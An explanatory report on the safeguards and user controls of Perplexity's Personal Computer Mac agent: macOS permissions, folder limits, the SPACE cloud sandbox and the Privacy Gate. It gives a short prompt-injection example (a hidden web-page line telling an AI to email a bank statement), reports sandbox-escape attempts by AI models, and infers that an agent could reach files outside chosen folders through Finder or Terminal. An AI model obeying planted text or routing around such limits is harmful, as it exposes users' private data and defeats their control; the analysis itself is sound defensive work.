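# Safeguards and User Control in Perplexity's Personal Computer

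## What is Personal Computer, and what control did Perplexity promise?

Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, sells an AI agent for the Mac called Personal Computer. The agent can read and change files, operate apps such as Messages and Mail, and use the web. It can work day and night if the Mac stays on. Perplexity announced the agent in March 2026 and promised that users would stay in control. They would approve sensitive actions, get a record of what the agent had done, and have a kill switch to stop it immediately. Perplexity made more promises with the releases in April and May.

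An agent is an AI system that takes actions with software tools to reach a goal, instead of only answering questions. If a user asks an agent to tidy a downloads folder, it opens the folder, makes sub-folders and moves the files, whereas a chatbot would only give advice. The user supplies the goal, and the AI model inside the agent picks a step, runs it, checks the result and picks the next, until the job looks finished. The user doesn't have to spell out the steps, but this also means that nobody has reviewed them beforehand.

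### Computer, Personal Computer and Comet

Computer came first, in late February 2026. It is a cloud agent that runs on Perplexity's servers, splits a general goal into tasks and assigns them to several AI models. *After months of quiet, Perplexity's CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment* (Goldman, 2026) reports 19 models at launch. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 directed the work and wrote code, Google's Gemini did deep research, xAI's Grok handled light tasks where speed mattered, and ChatGPT 5.2 handled broad searches and recalled details from long texts.

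Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, told Goldman that the cloud made the product safer. He likened agents that run on a user's own machine, with broad access to files, passwords and settings, to malware, because they can easily damage data or expose sensitive information. Two weeks later he announced a product that connects Computer to the user's own machine. This is partly consistent with his earlier position, because most of the AI processing stayed on Perplexity's servers. But the damage he had warned of comes from access, and an agent with permission to write to a Mac's disk can ruin files there even when it runs in a data centre.

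Personal Computer is that connection. In the words of Perplexity's Beejoli Shah, whom MacTech quoted, it "gives that cloud agent access to the local environment where work happens." It comes as part of Perplexity's Mac app, which reads and writes local files, operates other Mac apps and accepts instructions from an iPhone, while the planning and the heavier tasks run in the cloud. (Perplexity later added local processing, up to the fully offline mode in Hall's *Perplexity’s Computer can now run entirely on your Mac, even offline* (2026).)

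The agent can use online services in two ways. One is through a connector, an authorised link to an account such as Gmail or Slack. Once the user signs in and grants permission, the agent can fetch and send data through that link. Perplexity offers more than 400 connectors, according to HotHardware's *Perplexity’s Personal Computer AI Agent Is Now Available to All Mac Users*. The other is through Comet, Perplexity's web browser, released in July 2025, which lets the agent use web-based tools that have no connector, as MacRumors' *Perplexity's New Mac App Brings Personal Computer to Pro Users* explained. AppleInsider's *Perplexity's Personal Computer lets AI agents access your Mac mini's files* also described Comet's built-in AI helper, the Comet Assistant, as able to use and alter the Mac's files and apps through Personal Computer.

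### One request, from the to-do list to the sent message

Perplexity's favourite example is a to-do list. The user opens the Notes app, presses both Command keys to call up Personal Computer, and asks it to do the tasks on the list. According to the company, as quoted in Thurrott's *Perplexity Releases Personal Computer for Mac*, Computer then reads the note, reasons about how to do each task, and works across local files, iMessage, email, connected apps and the open web.

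Suppose the list has three items: tell a friend that Saturday's dinner has moved, send the landlord last month's electricity bill, and find a cheaper phone plan. Each task requires abilities that Perplexity has announced.

1. The Mac app passes the request and the text of the note to Computer, where a managing model breaks the list into subtasks and gives them to sub-agents. AppleInsider compared the managing model to a project manager, and noted that it may even order new software if a task needs some.
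2. For the dinner, the agent opens Messages on the Mac, finds the conversation with the friend and writes an iMessage.
3. For the bill, it searches the local folders, picks out the right file and writes an email with the file attached.
4. For the phone plan, one model searches the web while another compares the offers and writes up a table.
5. The managing model combines the results and reports back to the user.

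Two of the three errands end with the agent sending a message from the Mac under the user's name. An approval gate, where the agent must stop until the user allows a particular action, would matter most just before each message is sent. The agent stops there only if Perplexity counts sending the message as "sensitive", and the launch coverage doesn't list which actions qualify.

The errands also make the agent read text written by other people, including the friend's messages, the landlord's emails and phone companies' web pages. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which an AI model follows instructions that someone has planted in an email, web page or file. A web page about phone plans might contain a hidden line telling any AI assistant to email the reader's latest bank statement to a certain address, and a model that followed it could use all the access its user had granted. United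 Nations University's *Perplexity Comet* attributes the weakness to Comet processing the user's commands and website content together, without a reliable way to tell them apart.

### Release history, and what "always on" adds

Srinivas announced Personal Computer on 11 March 2026, the day of Perplexity's first developer conference, in San Francisco. At first there was only a waiting list, and access required Perplexity Max, the company's $200-a-month plan. Perplexity released the agent to Max subscribers on 16 April. On 7 May it released a new Mac app and opened the agent to Pro and Enterprise customers, which cut the minimum price to about $20 a month. Anyone can download the app, but the agent still requires a paid plan, although several headlines that day announced access for "all Mac users".

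The agent runs on any Mac with macOS 14 or later. Perplexity recommends a Mac mini, a small desktop machine that the owner can leave running, because the agent is designed to be always on, the feature Perplexity advertised most heavily. The Next Web's *Perplexity turns your Mac mini into a 24/7 AI agent* (2026) described software that watches for triggers, starts tasks on its own and continues working without the user present. A trigger could be as ordinary as an incoming email, so the agent may start work that nobody asked for that day, while nobody is at the screen.

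That affects how useful the promised controls are. Cult of Mac's *Perplexity wants Mac mini to be your AI project manager* found the kill switch and the audit trail reassuring in principle but objected that they "place the burden of vigilance squarely on the user". The objection is strong for overnight work, because someone asleep will not press a kill switch and will read the audit trail only in the morning. HotHardware described the agent as running quietly in the background until it needs the user to approve or decide something. This approval gate works better overnight because the agent has to wait for an answer, but it helps only with the actions that trigger it.

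### The promises and their dates

Perplexity made its promises at different times, though later summaries tend to combine them. The three core promises in the March announcement were approval of sensitive actions, an audit trail and a kill switch, as The Next Web and AppleInsider both reported. Neowin's *Perplexity launches Personal Computer* (2026) added that the user would be able to operate the kill switch remotely. A fourth promise, the ability to reverse actions, appears in Briefly's *Perplexity's Personal Computer turns your spare Mac into an AI agent*, a digest of The Verge's March report.

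The emphasis changed with the April release. MacRumors' *Perplexity Launches Personal Computer for Mac* and Engadget's *Perplexity brings its Personal Computer AI assistant to Mac* both reported that the agent creates files in a secure sandbox, an environment where code runs isolated from the rest of the system, and that its actions are "auditable and reversible". Engadget also quoted Perplexity as saying that such a system should feel like "a team you manage, not a rogue employee". Hall (2026), *Perplexity’s Personal Computer AI assistant feature launches on Mac for subscribers*, reproduced company text from April that added two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity on top of a password. The choice of folders appeared last, in heise online's *Perplexity Personal Computer for Mac now testable*, published after Pro and Enterprise customers had gained access.

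| Promised control | Earliest report | Source | What the promise covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of sensitive actions | March announcement | The Next Web, AppleInsider | The user must explicitly approve them |
| Full audit trail | March announcement | The Next Web | Every session |
| Kill switch | March announcement | The Next Web, Neowin | Immediate control, also from a distance |
| Reversible actions | March announcement; repeated 16 April | Briefly, MacRumors | Actions in general, with no stated exceptions |
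| Sandboxed files | 16 April | MacRumors, Engadget | Files that the agent creates |
| Two-factor authentication | 16 April | Hall | Tasks that the user starts from an iPhone |
| Chosen folders | After 7 May | heise online | Folders that the user selects during set-up |

The press relayed these promises, and none of the reports in the table tested them. Heise online repeated Perplexity's assurance that users can check and undo the agent's actions, but added that how this works in practice remained to be seen.

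The promise that users can choose which folders the agent may access has the least support. In March, according to Briefly, Perplexity advertised "full access to your files and apps", which is nearly the opposite of a folder limit. The April text described the agent as connecting to "any folder" to search, read and write files. That could mean every folder on the Mac or any folder the user decides to connect. If it meant the latter, users may already have had the choice in April. Only heise online, working from Perplexity's set-up instructions, states plainly that the user can choose the agent's folders. Under the same instructions, the user also grants accessibility permission, the macOS setting that lets the agent control the Mac, so the choice of folders covers only part of the access the user grants.

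Coverage of the approval feature changed between March and April. Neowin had reported that every sensitive action requires the user's explicit confirmation. At the April release, AppleInsider's *Personal Computer from Perplexity can make a Mac an always-on AI operator* (2026) said that actions "can require approval", and the reports by MacRumors, Engadget and Thurrott that day did not mention approval. Perplexity had probably not dropped the feature, since HotHardware still mentioned it in May. The change in wording matters because "requires" describes a rule, while "can require" would also fit a setting that the user has to find and switch on.

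Accounts of two-factor authentication also disagree. Perplexity's sentence, as Hall reproduced it, concerns a task that starts on an iPhone and continues on the Mac. AppleInsider described the check as a requirement "for sensitive actions", which would be a much broader safeguard if it also applied to work started on the Mac. Heise online reported that Perplexity wants access to a connected smartphone, for instance to confirm two-factor queries, and called this probably the most dangerous step in the set-up. The narrow reading has the best support because it rests on the company's own words. On that reading, the check helps prevent a stranger from controlling the Mac remotely, but it does not protect against the agent's mistakes in a task the owner started.

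The "sandbox" also offers less protection than the word suggests. The April wording applies to files that the agent creates, but the same release let the agent write to folders on the Mac and work inside Mail and Messages. In a May statement quoted in Thurrott's *Perplexity’s Personal Computer is Now Available for All Mac Users*, Perplexity said the sandbox was on its own servers. A sandbox there can confine faulty code that the agent writes and runs in it, but it offers no obvious protection to documents already on the Mac.

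Perplexity promised business customers more safeguards. On the day of the March announcement, it also introduced an enterprise version of Computer, which The Next Web reported came with an outside security attestation (SOC 2 Type II), single sign-on, audit logs and a separate sandbox for each query. Cult of Mac also mentioned an enterprise edition of the Comet browser, in which administrators decide where and how the browser's assistant may act. Perplexity announced these features for its enterprise products, so they may not be included when someone runs Personal Computer at home on a Pro or Max plan.

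The table doesn't include a safeguard that a user might expect, which is approval before the agent types personal data into a website. The closest safeguard is in Comet and predates Personal Computer. In November 2025 Perplexity gave the Comet Assistant new controls, and ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* reported that the assistant must get explicit permission before sensitive operations such as logging in or completing a purchase. Entering a home address or a date of birth in a form is neither of these, though Perplexity may count it as sensitive. The launch reports on Personal Computer include no equivalent promise, and they leave unclear whether Comet's permission requests still appear when Personal Computer is operating the browser.

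## Does choosing folders limit what the agent can reach?

Choosing folders only partly limits what the agent can reach. It limits which files Personal Computer opens directly, but the agent also operates Mac apps, uses online accounts through connectors and browses with Comet. No known documentation shows that the folder choice restricts any of these. A user who connects a single project folder may still have given the agent access to their email, their messages and the rest of the disk, depending on macOS permissions, which the user sets separately.

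### What connecting a folder does

Castellano's Perplexity help article, *What is Personal Computer?*, tells users to connect any folder on the Mac, after which Computer can read, write and search the files in it. Because the instruction is addressed to the user, "any folder" probably means any folder the user picks. This helps clarify the same ambiguous phrase in the April wording and fits the set-up process that heise online described.

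Connecting a folder gives the agent both read and write access, and Perplexity documents no read-only option. Someone who connects a folder of receipts so that the agent can add them up has also allowed it to change them. A cautious user could connect a folder of copies instead. The help article doesn't mention sub-folders, but if access extends to them, as it normally would, connecting the whole home folder would let the agent reach almost all of the user's files.

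It is also unclear what enforces the limit. Perplexity's app could keep a list of connected folders and refuse to open anything else, macOS could block the app from other folders, or both. A block by macOS would hold even if Perplexity's code had a bug or the AI model did something unexpected, but a list inside the app could fail in either case.

### The macOS permissions underneath

Five macOS permissions matter here. The user finds them under Privacy & Security in System Settings and grants them app by app.

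Files and Folders covers the places where most people keep their documents. Since macOS 10.15, apps have needed the user's consent to open files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive and network volumes, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. When the user picks a file or folder in an ordinary Open or Save dialog, macOS also treats that choice as permission. The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025) calls this "intent", as opposed to consent.

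Apple's list doesn't include folders the user creates elsewhere, such as a Taxes folder at the top level of the home folder. Apps from the Mac App Store can't open such a folder until the user picks it, because Apple requires them to run in its App Sandbox (a macOS feature, separate from Perplexity's cloud sandbox). Apple doesn't require this of apps distributed as direct downloads, as Perplexity's is. If Perplexity hasn't adopted the App Sandbox voluntarily, macOS would let its app read the Taxes folder without asking the user, and only Perplexity's own limit would keep the agent out.

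Withdrawing access can also be harder than granting it. daily.dev's *Why you can't trust Privacy & Security*, a summary of an Eclectic Light Company post, reports that an app can keep full access to a folder the user once picked in an Open dialog, even while System Settings shows the app as blocked. The only reliable remedy it gives is a reset command in Terminal followed by a restart. If Perplexity's folder picker uses the standard dialog, which is likely but undocumented, removing a folder in System Settings might not end the agent's access to it.

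Full Disk Access is much broader. It gives an app access to all files on the Mac, including data from Mail, Messages and Safari, Time Machine backups and some administrative settings for all users, according to Apple's *Change Privacy & Security settings on Mac*. Tenable's *2.6.2.1 Audit Full Disk Access for Applications*, a security checklist, recommends reserving it for verified developers with a real operational need, such as security monitoring. An AI assistant that sorts a downloads folder probably wouldn't meet that standard.

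The Accessibility permission exists for assistive software, such as tools for using a Mac without a mouse. An app with this permission can press buttons, type text and read what other apps display. Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* warns that the permission also gives apps access to contacts, calendars and other information, and advises users to grant it only to apps they know and trust.

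Automation lets one app send commands to another. An app can then use the second app's features without the user opening it, as Apple's *Allow apps to control other apps on Mac* explains. For example, an app could tell Mail to create a message without moving the mouse pointer. The user can allow control of one app and refuse another, so Automation offers finer control than Accessibility traditionally has. But an agent that isn't allowed to send commands to Messages could still click and type in the Messages window if it has Accessibility permission.

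The fifth permission, Screen & System Audio Recording, lets an app capture the display and the Mac's sound. An AI model that can interpret images could read an open email or bank statement in a screenshot, no matter which folder or server the data came from. The permission doesn't allow clicking or typing, so an agent would need it only to see what it is doing.

### Which permissions does Perplexity request?

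Accessibility is the only one of the five permissions that a reliable source names. Heise online reported that the set-up asks for it "among other things", but did not name the others.

Perplexity's app almost certainly needs some kind of file permission if the user connects a folder in a protected place such as Documents, though picking the folder in an Open dialog might be enough. An unofficial guide by Times of AI lists granting Full Disk Access as a set-up step, so that the agent can read and organise local files, but neither Perplexity nor any stronger source confirms this. If the guide is right, macOS would no longer protect the user's files from the app, and only Perplexity's own code would keep the agent within the chosen folders.

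No source establishes whether Perplexity requests the Automation or Screen Recording permissions. The agent could operate Mail and Messages through Accessibility, Automation, or both. Users can check their own Mac by opening Privacy & Security after set-up and looking for Perplexity and Comet in each permission's list.

In August 2026 OpenAI released a ChatGPT plugin that searches, summarises and sends messages in Apple's Messages app. Sataua (2026) reported in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* that the plugin requires permission for AppleScript (a language for commanding other apps), Accessibility and Full Disk Access. OpenAI said it relied on existing macOS capabilities because Apple had built no special iMessage interface for it. Perplexity advertises similar work in Messages and presumably faces the same constraints, but an agent that only reads conversations on the screen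 could work without Full Disk Access.

### Can the agent go around the folder limit through an app?

Suppose the user connects only a folder called Projects, and last year's tax return is in Documents. The agent can't open the return with its own file tools. But the help article lists Finder, the Mac's file manager, among the apps that Computer can operate, along with Mail, Slack, Messages and Notes. The agent could use Finder to browse to Documents and read the return in Preview. It could also attach the file to an email in Mail. Finder, Preview and Mail would open the file with their own access, not that of Perplexity's app.

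This is an inference from the design, and nobody appears to have published a test of it on Personal Computer, but Apple's documentation makes it plausible. Apple requires the user's permission for accessibility and automation to help ensure that these abilities "don't circumvent other protections". That permission is the safeguard, and Personal Computer's set-up asks the user to grant it for at least one of the two.

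Terminal, the Mac's command-line app, might let the agent reach files outside the chosen folders. *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (The Eclectic Light Company, 2025) explains that TCC, the part of macOS that checks app permissions, traces each action back to a responsible app and applies that app's permissions. Commands run in Terminal therefore use Terminal's permissions, and many programmers have given Terminal Full Disk Access. If the agent typed a command there, it could benefit from that access even if the user had never granted it to Perplexity. Open dialogs pose a related problem because macOS treats a selection in one as evidence of what the user wants, and an agent that can click in other apps may be able to make that selection itself.

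Perplexity could prevent all this by programming the agent to refuse any file outside the connected folders, whichever app displays it, or by keeping the agent out of Finder and Terminal altogether. No available documentation shows that it does either. The help article describes folder access and app control as separate features and doesn't connect them. It also mentions "on-device authorization" for sensitive steps, which might interrupt the agent before it opens the tax return, but that is an approval step and not a folder limit.

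Two short news items on the local mode that Perplexity added in October come closest to an answer. *Perplexity Computer* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the agent runs code and reaches apps from isolated environments with limited permissions, so its access to files and apps depends on what the user has granted. *Perplexity Computer's Local-First Approach to Agents* (Voorhees, 2026) also describes a sandboxed environment for code and tools. This suggests that a user can withhold Messages or Mail, but an app the user allows might still show the agent files from outside the connected folders. Because both items are about the local mode, they may not describe how the agent behaves when the cloud directs it.

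Choosing folders is still worthwhile. The agent probably does most of its file work directly, since that is quicker and more reliable than clicking through Finder. In that case, a botched bulk rename would damage only the connected folders. The limit is much weaker at keeping files secret. A user can test this by putting a harmless text file outside the connected folders and asking the agent to open it in Finder and report its contents. A refusal would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that the agent always refuses.

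### Routes to email, iMessage and a tax file

The table applies this to three kinds of personal data, all outside the connected folders. The settings are based on Apple's documentation and on how connectors and websites work. The last column is partly inference, because Perplexity hasn't documented how far choosing folders limits the agent's access.

| Data | Route | What governs it | Does the folder choice affect it? |
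|---|---|---|---|
| Email | File: Mail's stored messages | Full Disk Access | It should block direct reading |
| Email | App: the agent operates Mail | Accessibility or Automation | No documented effect |
| Email | Connector: for example Gmail | The permission given when the user linked the account | No |
| Email | Browser: webmail in Comet | Whether Comet is logged in to the account | No |
| iMessage | File: the Messages database | Full Disk Access | It should block direct reading |
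| iMessage | App: the agent operates Messages | Accessibility or Automation | No documented effect |
| iMessage | Connector | None documented | Not applicable |
| iMessage | Browser | None known | Not applicable |
| Tax file | File: direct reading from the disk | Files and Folders or Full Disk Access, if the location is protected | Yes, this is its main purpose |
| Tax file | App: Finder, Preview or a Mail attachment | Accessibility or Automation | No documented effect |
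| Tax file | Connector: a copy in online storage or an old email | The permission given when the user linked the account | No |
| Tax file | Browser: an upload from the disk, or an online copy | Comet's file access and its logins | No documented effect on uploads; none on online copies |

The file route to iMessage is the best protected. The documentation of macos-messages, a small tool that reads the Messages database, attributes its "Cannot read" error to missing Full Disk Access. If a user refuses that permission, macOS therefore blocks this route, whatever Perplexity's app does. The agent can still use the app route to read any conversation it can open in Messages.

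Messages also contain other people's words. Paul Walsh, a security expert whom Sataua interviewed about the ChatGPT plugin, compared the access to spyware and objected that the people he messages would never learn that a third party could read what they wrote. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout found the term a little too strong, because the user has to switch the feature on, but he still saw "significant risk" to a channel that people consider secure. The same concern applies to any agent that can read Messages. Encryption doesn't prevent this access, because it protects an iMessage between devices and the agent reads it after it arrives.

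### Apple's finer permissions

Apple has begun to let users limit which apps an automation tool can control, which Perplexity's folder choice does not do. In macOS 27.2, a single switch, "Device Control and Data Access", let an app view and send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app. Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, quoted a 9to5Mac report that version 27.3 splits this switch in two, with one part for assistive technologies and the other for apps that automate tasks. For apps that automate tasks, the user can choose which other apps they may control, for instance Mail but not Messages. Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*, linked the change to AI agents.

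The second beta, from November 2026, also changes Full Disk Access. When the user adds an app, the default button is now "Choose Folders", according to Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*. To grant full access, the user has to click "Bypass System Protections", confirm each type of data separately and enter a password.

This could let macOS itself limit which folders and apps Personal Computer can reach. But existing users won't get these limits automatically, because Apple leaves earlier permissions in effect. Someone who set up the agent in May would probably have to revoke its permissions and grant them again. Tsai, who develops Mac software, also complained that apps can't request specific folders or check which ones the user has allowed. The user may therefore have separate folder lists in Perplexity's app and System Settings, with nothing to keep them in sync. Tsai also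 wanted a read-only option, and reported that customers still write to him about permissions that don't work properly or apps that don't appear in the permission lists.

If the user chooses Finder as one of the apps the agent may control, the agent can reach much of what the folder limit excluded, because Finder can display nearly everything in the user's account.

### What a separate Mac or account isolates

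In *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop*, software engineer Sophie Alpert (2025) argued that desktop operating systems don't have strong boundaries between the programs on one machine, and that there is no good way to give an agent access to everything except the password manager and the bank. Apple's new choices reduce the problem, but keeping sensitive data somewhere else is a more thorough solution.

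A dedicated Mac mini keeps personal files away from the agent, at least while it is new, because its disk starts out empty. Perplexity doesn't present it as a privacy measure, though. If a tax return was never on the Mac mini, the agent can't find it there through Finder, Terminal or any other app, even if Perplexity's folder limit fails completely. Passwords and browser logins stored only on the user's main Mac also stay out of reach.

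Personal tasks can give the agent access to more of the user's data. To text a friend about Saturday's dinner from the user's own iMessage address, the agent needs the user's Apple Account signed in to Messages on the Mac mini. If message syncing is on, years of conversations are copied there too. To email the landlord, the agent needs a mail account, which also contains old mail. If the user turns on iCloud Drive and syncs the Documents folder, the tax return ends up on the Mac mini as well. Changes also sync back, so a file the agent deletes on the Mac mini can disappear from the main Mac.

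The boundary doesn't limit connectors, because they get their data from the online service and not from either Mac's disk. A Gmail connector, for example, can fetch the same data even if the user buys a second computer.

A separate macOS account on the user's existing Mac is cheaper. macOS normally keeps one user's private folders closed to another, so an agent in its own account can't simply browse the owner's documents. The account should be a standard one. AppleVis' *A Guide to Information Security and Privacy on macOS* describes an administrator as having unlimited access to the system and all its files, including the ability to modify or delete other users' accounts and files. Full Disk Access also weakens the separation, since it includes some administrative settings for all users. As Alpert observed, hardly anyone divides their work between accounts.

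Either arrangement works best with its own Apple Account, a mailbox created for the agent, and copies of only the files it needs. This setup would suit sorting documents or researching phone plans. But the agent would write to the friend from an unfamiliar address and have no earlier messages to consult, so the user would lose much of the convenience that Perplexity advertises.

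## Where does the work run, and what leaves the Mac?

When Personal Computer launched, most of its AI processing ran on Perplexity's servers, and it still does when the user starts a task in the cloud. The Mac supplies the files and apps, so any data a cloud model has to read from them must be sent off the machine. Since September 2026, users whose Macs have enough memory have been able to run some or all of the processing on the Mac.

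### What happens when the agent summarises a document

Suppose the user asks for a one-page summary of a lease in a connected folder. Judging by how Perplexity describes the system, the steps are probably these:

1. The Mac app sends the request to Computer in the cloud.
2. The managing model there tells the app to open the lease.
3. The app reads the lease from the disk and sends its contents to Perplexity's servers.
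4. Perplexity passes the text to the model that will write the summary, which may belong to another company.
5. The summary comes back to the Mac.

A cloud model can't summarise text it hasn't received, so the text has to leave the Mac. Other jobs, such as tidying a folder, may need less. The agent might send only the file names, though a name like "Divorce settlement.pdf" already reveals a lot. If a cloud model needs to see an app's window to operate it, the contents of that window also leave the Mac, including any conversation on screen in Messages.

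The user has limited control over which companies' models read the lease. When Perplexity later added hybrid compute, Voorhees (2026) reported in *Perplexity Introduces ‘Hybrid Compute’ for Computer Agent on Apple Silicon Macs* that the user selects the cloud model that directs the work, but Perplexity chooses the helper models. A user who picks Claude because they trust Anthropic may still have another company's model read their lease.

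### How SPACE isolates work in the cloud

Perplexity announced a new sandbox platform for Computer on 15 July 2026. The name, SPACE, stands for Sandboxed Platform for Agentic Code Execution, and Perplexity says that all Computer sessions run on it, according to Karo (2026), in *What Is Perplexity SPACE?*

Each task gets its own microVM, a small virtual machine that behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. SPACE creates these with Firecracker, open-source software from Amazon Web Services. SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity launches secure sandbox to make its AI agents secure and powerful* (2026) explained that ordinary virtual machines isolate programs well but start slowly, while containers, a lighter alternative, start fast but lack hardware-level isolation. Firecracker combines much of the speed of containers with the isolation of virtual machines. If the agent writes a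 faulty script while analysing a spreadsheet, the script can ruin the copy of the spreadsheet in its own microVM, but it would have to break out of the virtual machine to reach another customer's task.

SPACE can take snapshots of a sandbox's files and working memory as often as every minute, so that long tasks can resume after an interruption. It can keep a session for up to a week, so a user who leaves halfway through a task can return days later and continue. Snapshots also let Perplexity branch a session into several sandboxes.

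If the agent loads the lease into a sandbox, the text could remain in a snapshot of the session for up to a week, even if the user deletes the original from the Mac an hour later. It is unclear whether Perplexity deletes a snapshot sooner when the task ends. A saved session also complicates the kill switch, because the platform can resume it.

SiliconANGLE reported that users bring their own encryption keys for data in the sandbox and that new sandboxes can't read the data once a user revokes the key. The article called this "completely secure", which goes too far because a sandbox that is already running may have decrypted the data before the user revokes the key. Customer-controlled keys are also mainly a feature of business cloud services, so a home user on a Pro plan may not have them.

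### What credential isolation prevents

SPACE keeps passwords, access keys and other credentials outside the sandbox. Suppose code in the sandbox needs the user's latest Gmail messages. According to Perplexity, the code sends its request to a service outside the microVM, which adds the credential and forwards the request to Google. The code receives the messages but never the credential.

SPACE keeps access keys out of the sandbox, so they can't be stolen from it. If a key were stored next to the agent's code, a bug or an instruction planted in a web page could expose it, and a thief could then use it from another computer long after the task was over.

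The agent can still misuse its access while the task is running. If the user has authorised it to send email, a mistaken request to send the lease to the wrong person carries a valid credential and looks like any other request. Perplexity also restricts which destinations a sandbox can contact. This should stop code from uploading files to an unknown server, but Gmail is a permitted destination, and an email can carry an attachment to any address.

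Most of the evidence on SPACE comes from Perplexity. Goodtech's *Agents IA en roue libre* (2026) reported that all 118 attempts by advanced AI models to escape the sandbox failed. That is encouraging, but 118 failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.5% (at 95% confidence), even if the attempts were independent and typical of real attacks. Perplexity made SPACE open source in October (Albergotti, 2026, *Perplexity to give away its AI security software*), so outside researchers can now examine the code and attack it themselves.

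### Why a cloud sandbox doesn't confine the agent on the Mac

Isolating code in the cloud does not by itself limit what the agent does on the Mac. SPACE isolates the microVM, but Personal Computer is designed to send instructions across that boundary to the user's machine. If the managing model wrongly identifies a folder's contents as duplicates and tells the Mac app to delete the folder, the app carries out the instruction like any other, using the permissions the user granted. No code has to escape the microVM for this to happen.

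The 118 escape attempts therefore have little bearing on this risk. The controls that matter for the folder are on the Mac: macOS permissions, the choice of folders, any approval request and a backup. SPACE mainly protects Perplexity's infrastructure, other customers and the user's credentials.

### Portable Computer keeps the task on the user's machine

Perplexity began to offer local processing with Portable Computer, a version of Computer that runs on the user's own hardware. On 25 August 2026, NVIDIA announced Portable Computer's arrival on the DGX Spark, a desktop-sized AI computer. It is a separate product from Personal Computer and didn't run on Macs at launch.

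Every task starts on the user's machine. When the local model reaches a step it can't handle reliably, Portable Computer asks the user whether it may send that step to a cloud model, and the answer then returns to the local task. Tom's Guide's *Perplexity's new local-first AI runs on your PC* pointed out that asking matters because a "local" assistant becomes much less private if it quietly uses the cloud whenever the work gets difficult. According to TechSpot, Perplexity's Nate Kupp said at a press conference that the app would ask before sending any data to the cloud.

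The model decides when to ask, subject to the user's approval. If it overestimates its own ability and doesn't ask, the data stays private but the model might do the job badly. In Perplexity's own research, the local Qwen model completed 59.6% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents that work through a command line, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed 82.4%. The local model reached 73% when it could consult Opus 5. When an agent can change files, weaker performance can damage them as well as produce poorer answers.

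Portable Computer can also search the web and connect to Gmail, Slack, Google Drive and GitHub. These tasks require sending some data off the machine, such as search terms, even if every model runs locally. Tom's Guide wanted more detail about what the agent can access from its local sandbox and how the permissions work.

### Hybrid compute checks data before it goes to the cloud

Hybrid compute, which Perplexity released for the Mac on 1 September 2026, works in the opposite direction. A task starts in the cloud, where a large model plans the work and searches the web. When a step involves sensitive data, the cloud model can pass that step to a smaller model on the Mac. In the lease example, the cloud model might research tenants' rights while the local model reads the contract.

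A program called the Privacy Gate runs on the Mac and checks prompts, tool output, and the agent's memory and logs before anything reaches the cloud, according to the company fact sheet in MacTech's *Perplexity introduces hybrid computing on the Mac* (2026). It looks for names, addresses, account numbers and secrets such as passwords.

Accounts differ slightly on who decides where the flagged part of a task runs. According to the fact sheet, the user does. Cult of Mac's *Perplexity Hybrid Compute splits AI tasks between your Mac and the cloud* reported that the gate can process the step locally, mask the sensitive details, refuse the action or ask the user. The gate is strictest with credentials, payment card numbers and government IDs. Both accounts could be right if the gate settles some cases by rule and asks the user about the others. Engadget's *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive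 tasks between cloud and local AI* added that the user can review the flagged files before the work begins, in case the gate has missed something. The user can also choose to send the flagged data to a cloud model.

Business customers get more control because their administrators can set one sensitivity policy for the whole organisation and see a full record of what leaves each device. The fact sheet includes no promise of such a record for individual subscribers, who would find it just as useful.

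Two routes may bypass the gate, although Perplexity hasn't documented either. If a connector fetches an email from Gmail straight to Perplexity's cloud, the email never passes through the Mac. And if the user starts a task on an iPhone, the request may reach the cloud before the Mac gets involved. Voorhees saw a demonstration in which a business owner started research on pricing from an iPhone while her private price data stayed on her Mac. The gate protected files on the Mac in that case, but it may not protect what someone types on the phone.

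### How much sensitive data does the Privacy Gate miss?

The gate depends on a classifier, an AI model that labels pieces of text as sensitive or harmless. Perplexity has published one for this purpose. According to Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking-MLX*, the version for Macs found about 75% of the characters of personal data in the company's benchmark of 13,479 documents, and only 41% of the characters it flagged were personal data. It did far better on a different set of 47,728 documents, with a combined score of about 95 out of 100.

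These results are for a June build, and Perplexity doesn't state whether the Mac app uses the same one. If the app's gate performs similarly, it will sometimes miss a name and let it go to the cloud without a warning. It will also raise false alarms, which send harmless work to a weaker local model or interrupt the user with a needless question. People who see many needless questions tend to stop reading them.

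The classifier also covers only some kinds of private information. Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking* uses nine categories, including names, addresses, dates, phone numbers and secrets, with one catch-all for other personal data. A memo about plans to close an office could be highly confidential and contain none of these. The model also gives each conversation an overall sensitivity score, which might flag such a memo, but the published results don't cover that score. The model can process at most 4,096 tokens at once, roughly 3,000 English words, so the app would have to check a long lease in pieces.

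Research on similar systems suggests that masking is less reliable than keeping the text on the device. *LLM-Redactor*, a study from April 2026, tested both methods on text full of personal details. Masking caught every email address, phone number and social security number, but missed 12.3% of people's names and 25.9% of organisations' names. Requests handled locally leaked nothing, but the system handled only 54% of requests with implicit private information this way.

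The choice of route can fail in a more basic way. *P2Skill* (2026) tested a system that splits a request into sub-tasks and sends some of them to the cloud. In one test, where a Llama model split the request, every patient name that leaked was in a sub-task the system had sent unchanged. Neither paper tested Perplexity's gate, but hybrid compute also divides a task and has to judge each part, so it could make the same error.

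Even when work is split correctly between the local and cloud models, private information can leave the Mac. After the local model reads the lease, the cloud model may need its findings to finish the job. A finding such as "The tenant is three months behind with the rent" contains no name or account number, but it reveals the most sensitive fact in the file. Cult of Mac gave the example of a lawyer whose local model turns privileged files into anonymised research questions. The privacy of that approach depends on how much the questions reveal about the case.

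### The local-first mode

On 20 October 2026 Perplexity brought fully local processing to the Mac. In the local-first mode, the AI model and the agent that directs the task run on the Mac, with or without an internet connection. Planning, reasoning and file processing can happen there, and files reach the cloud only if the user approves, as Hall reported. With permission, the agent can also work in Notes, Messages, Mail and Numbers.

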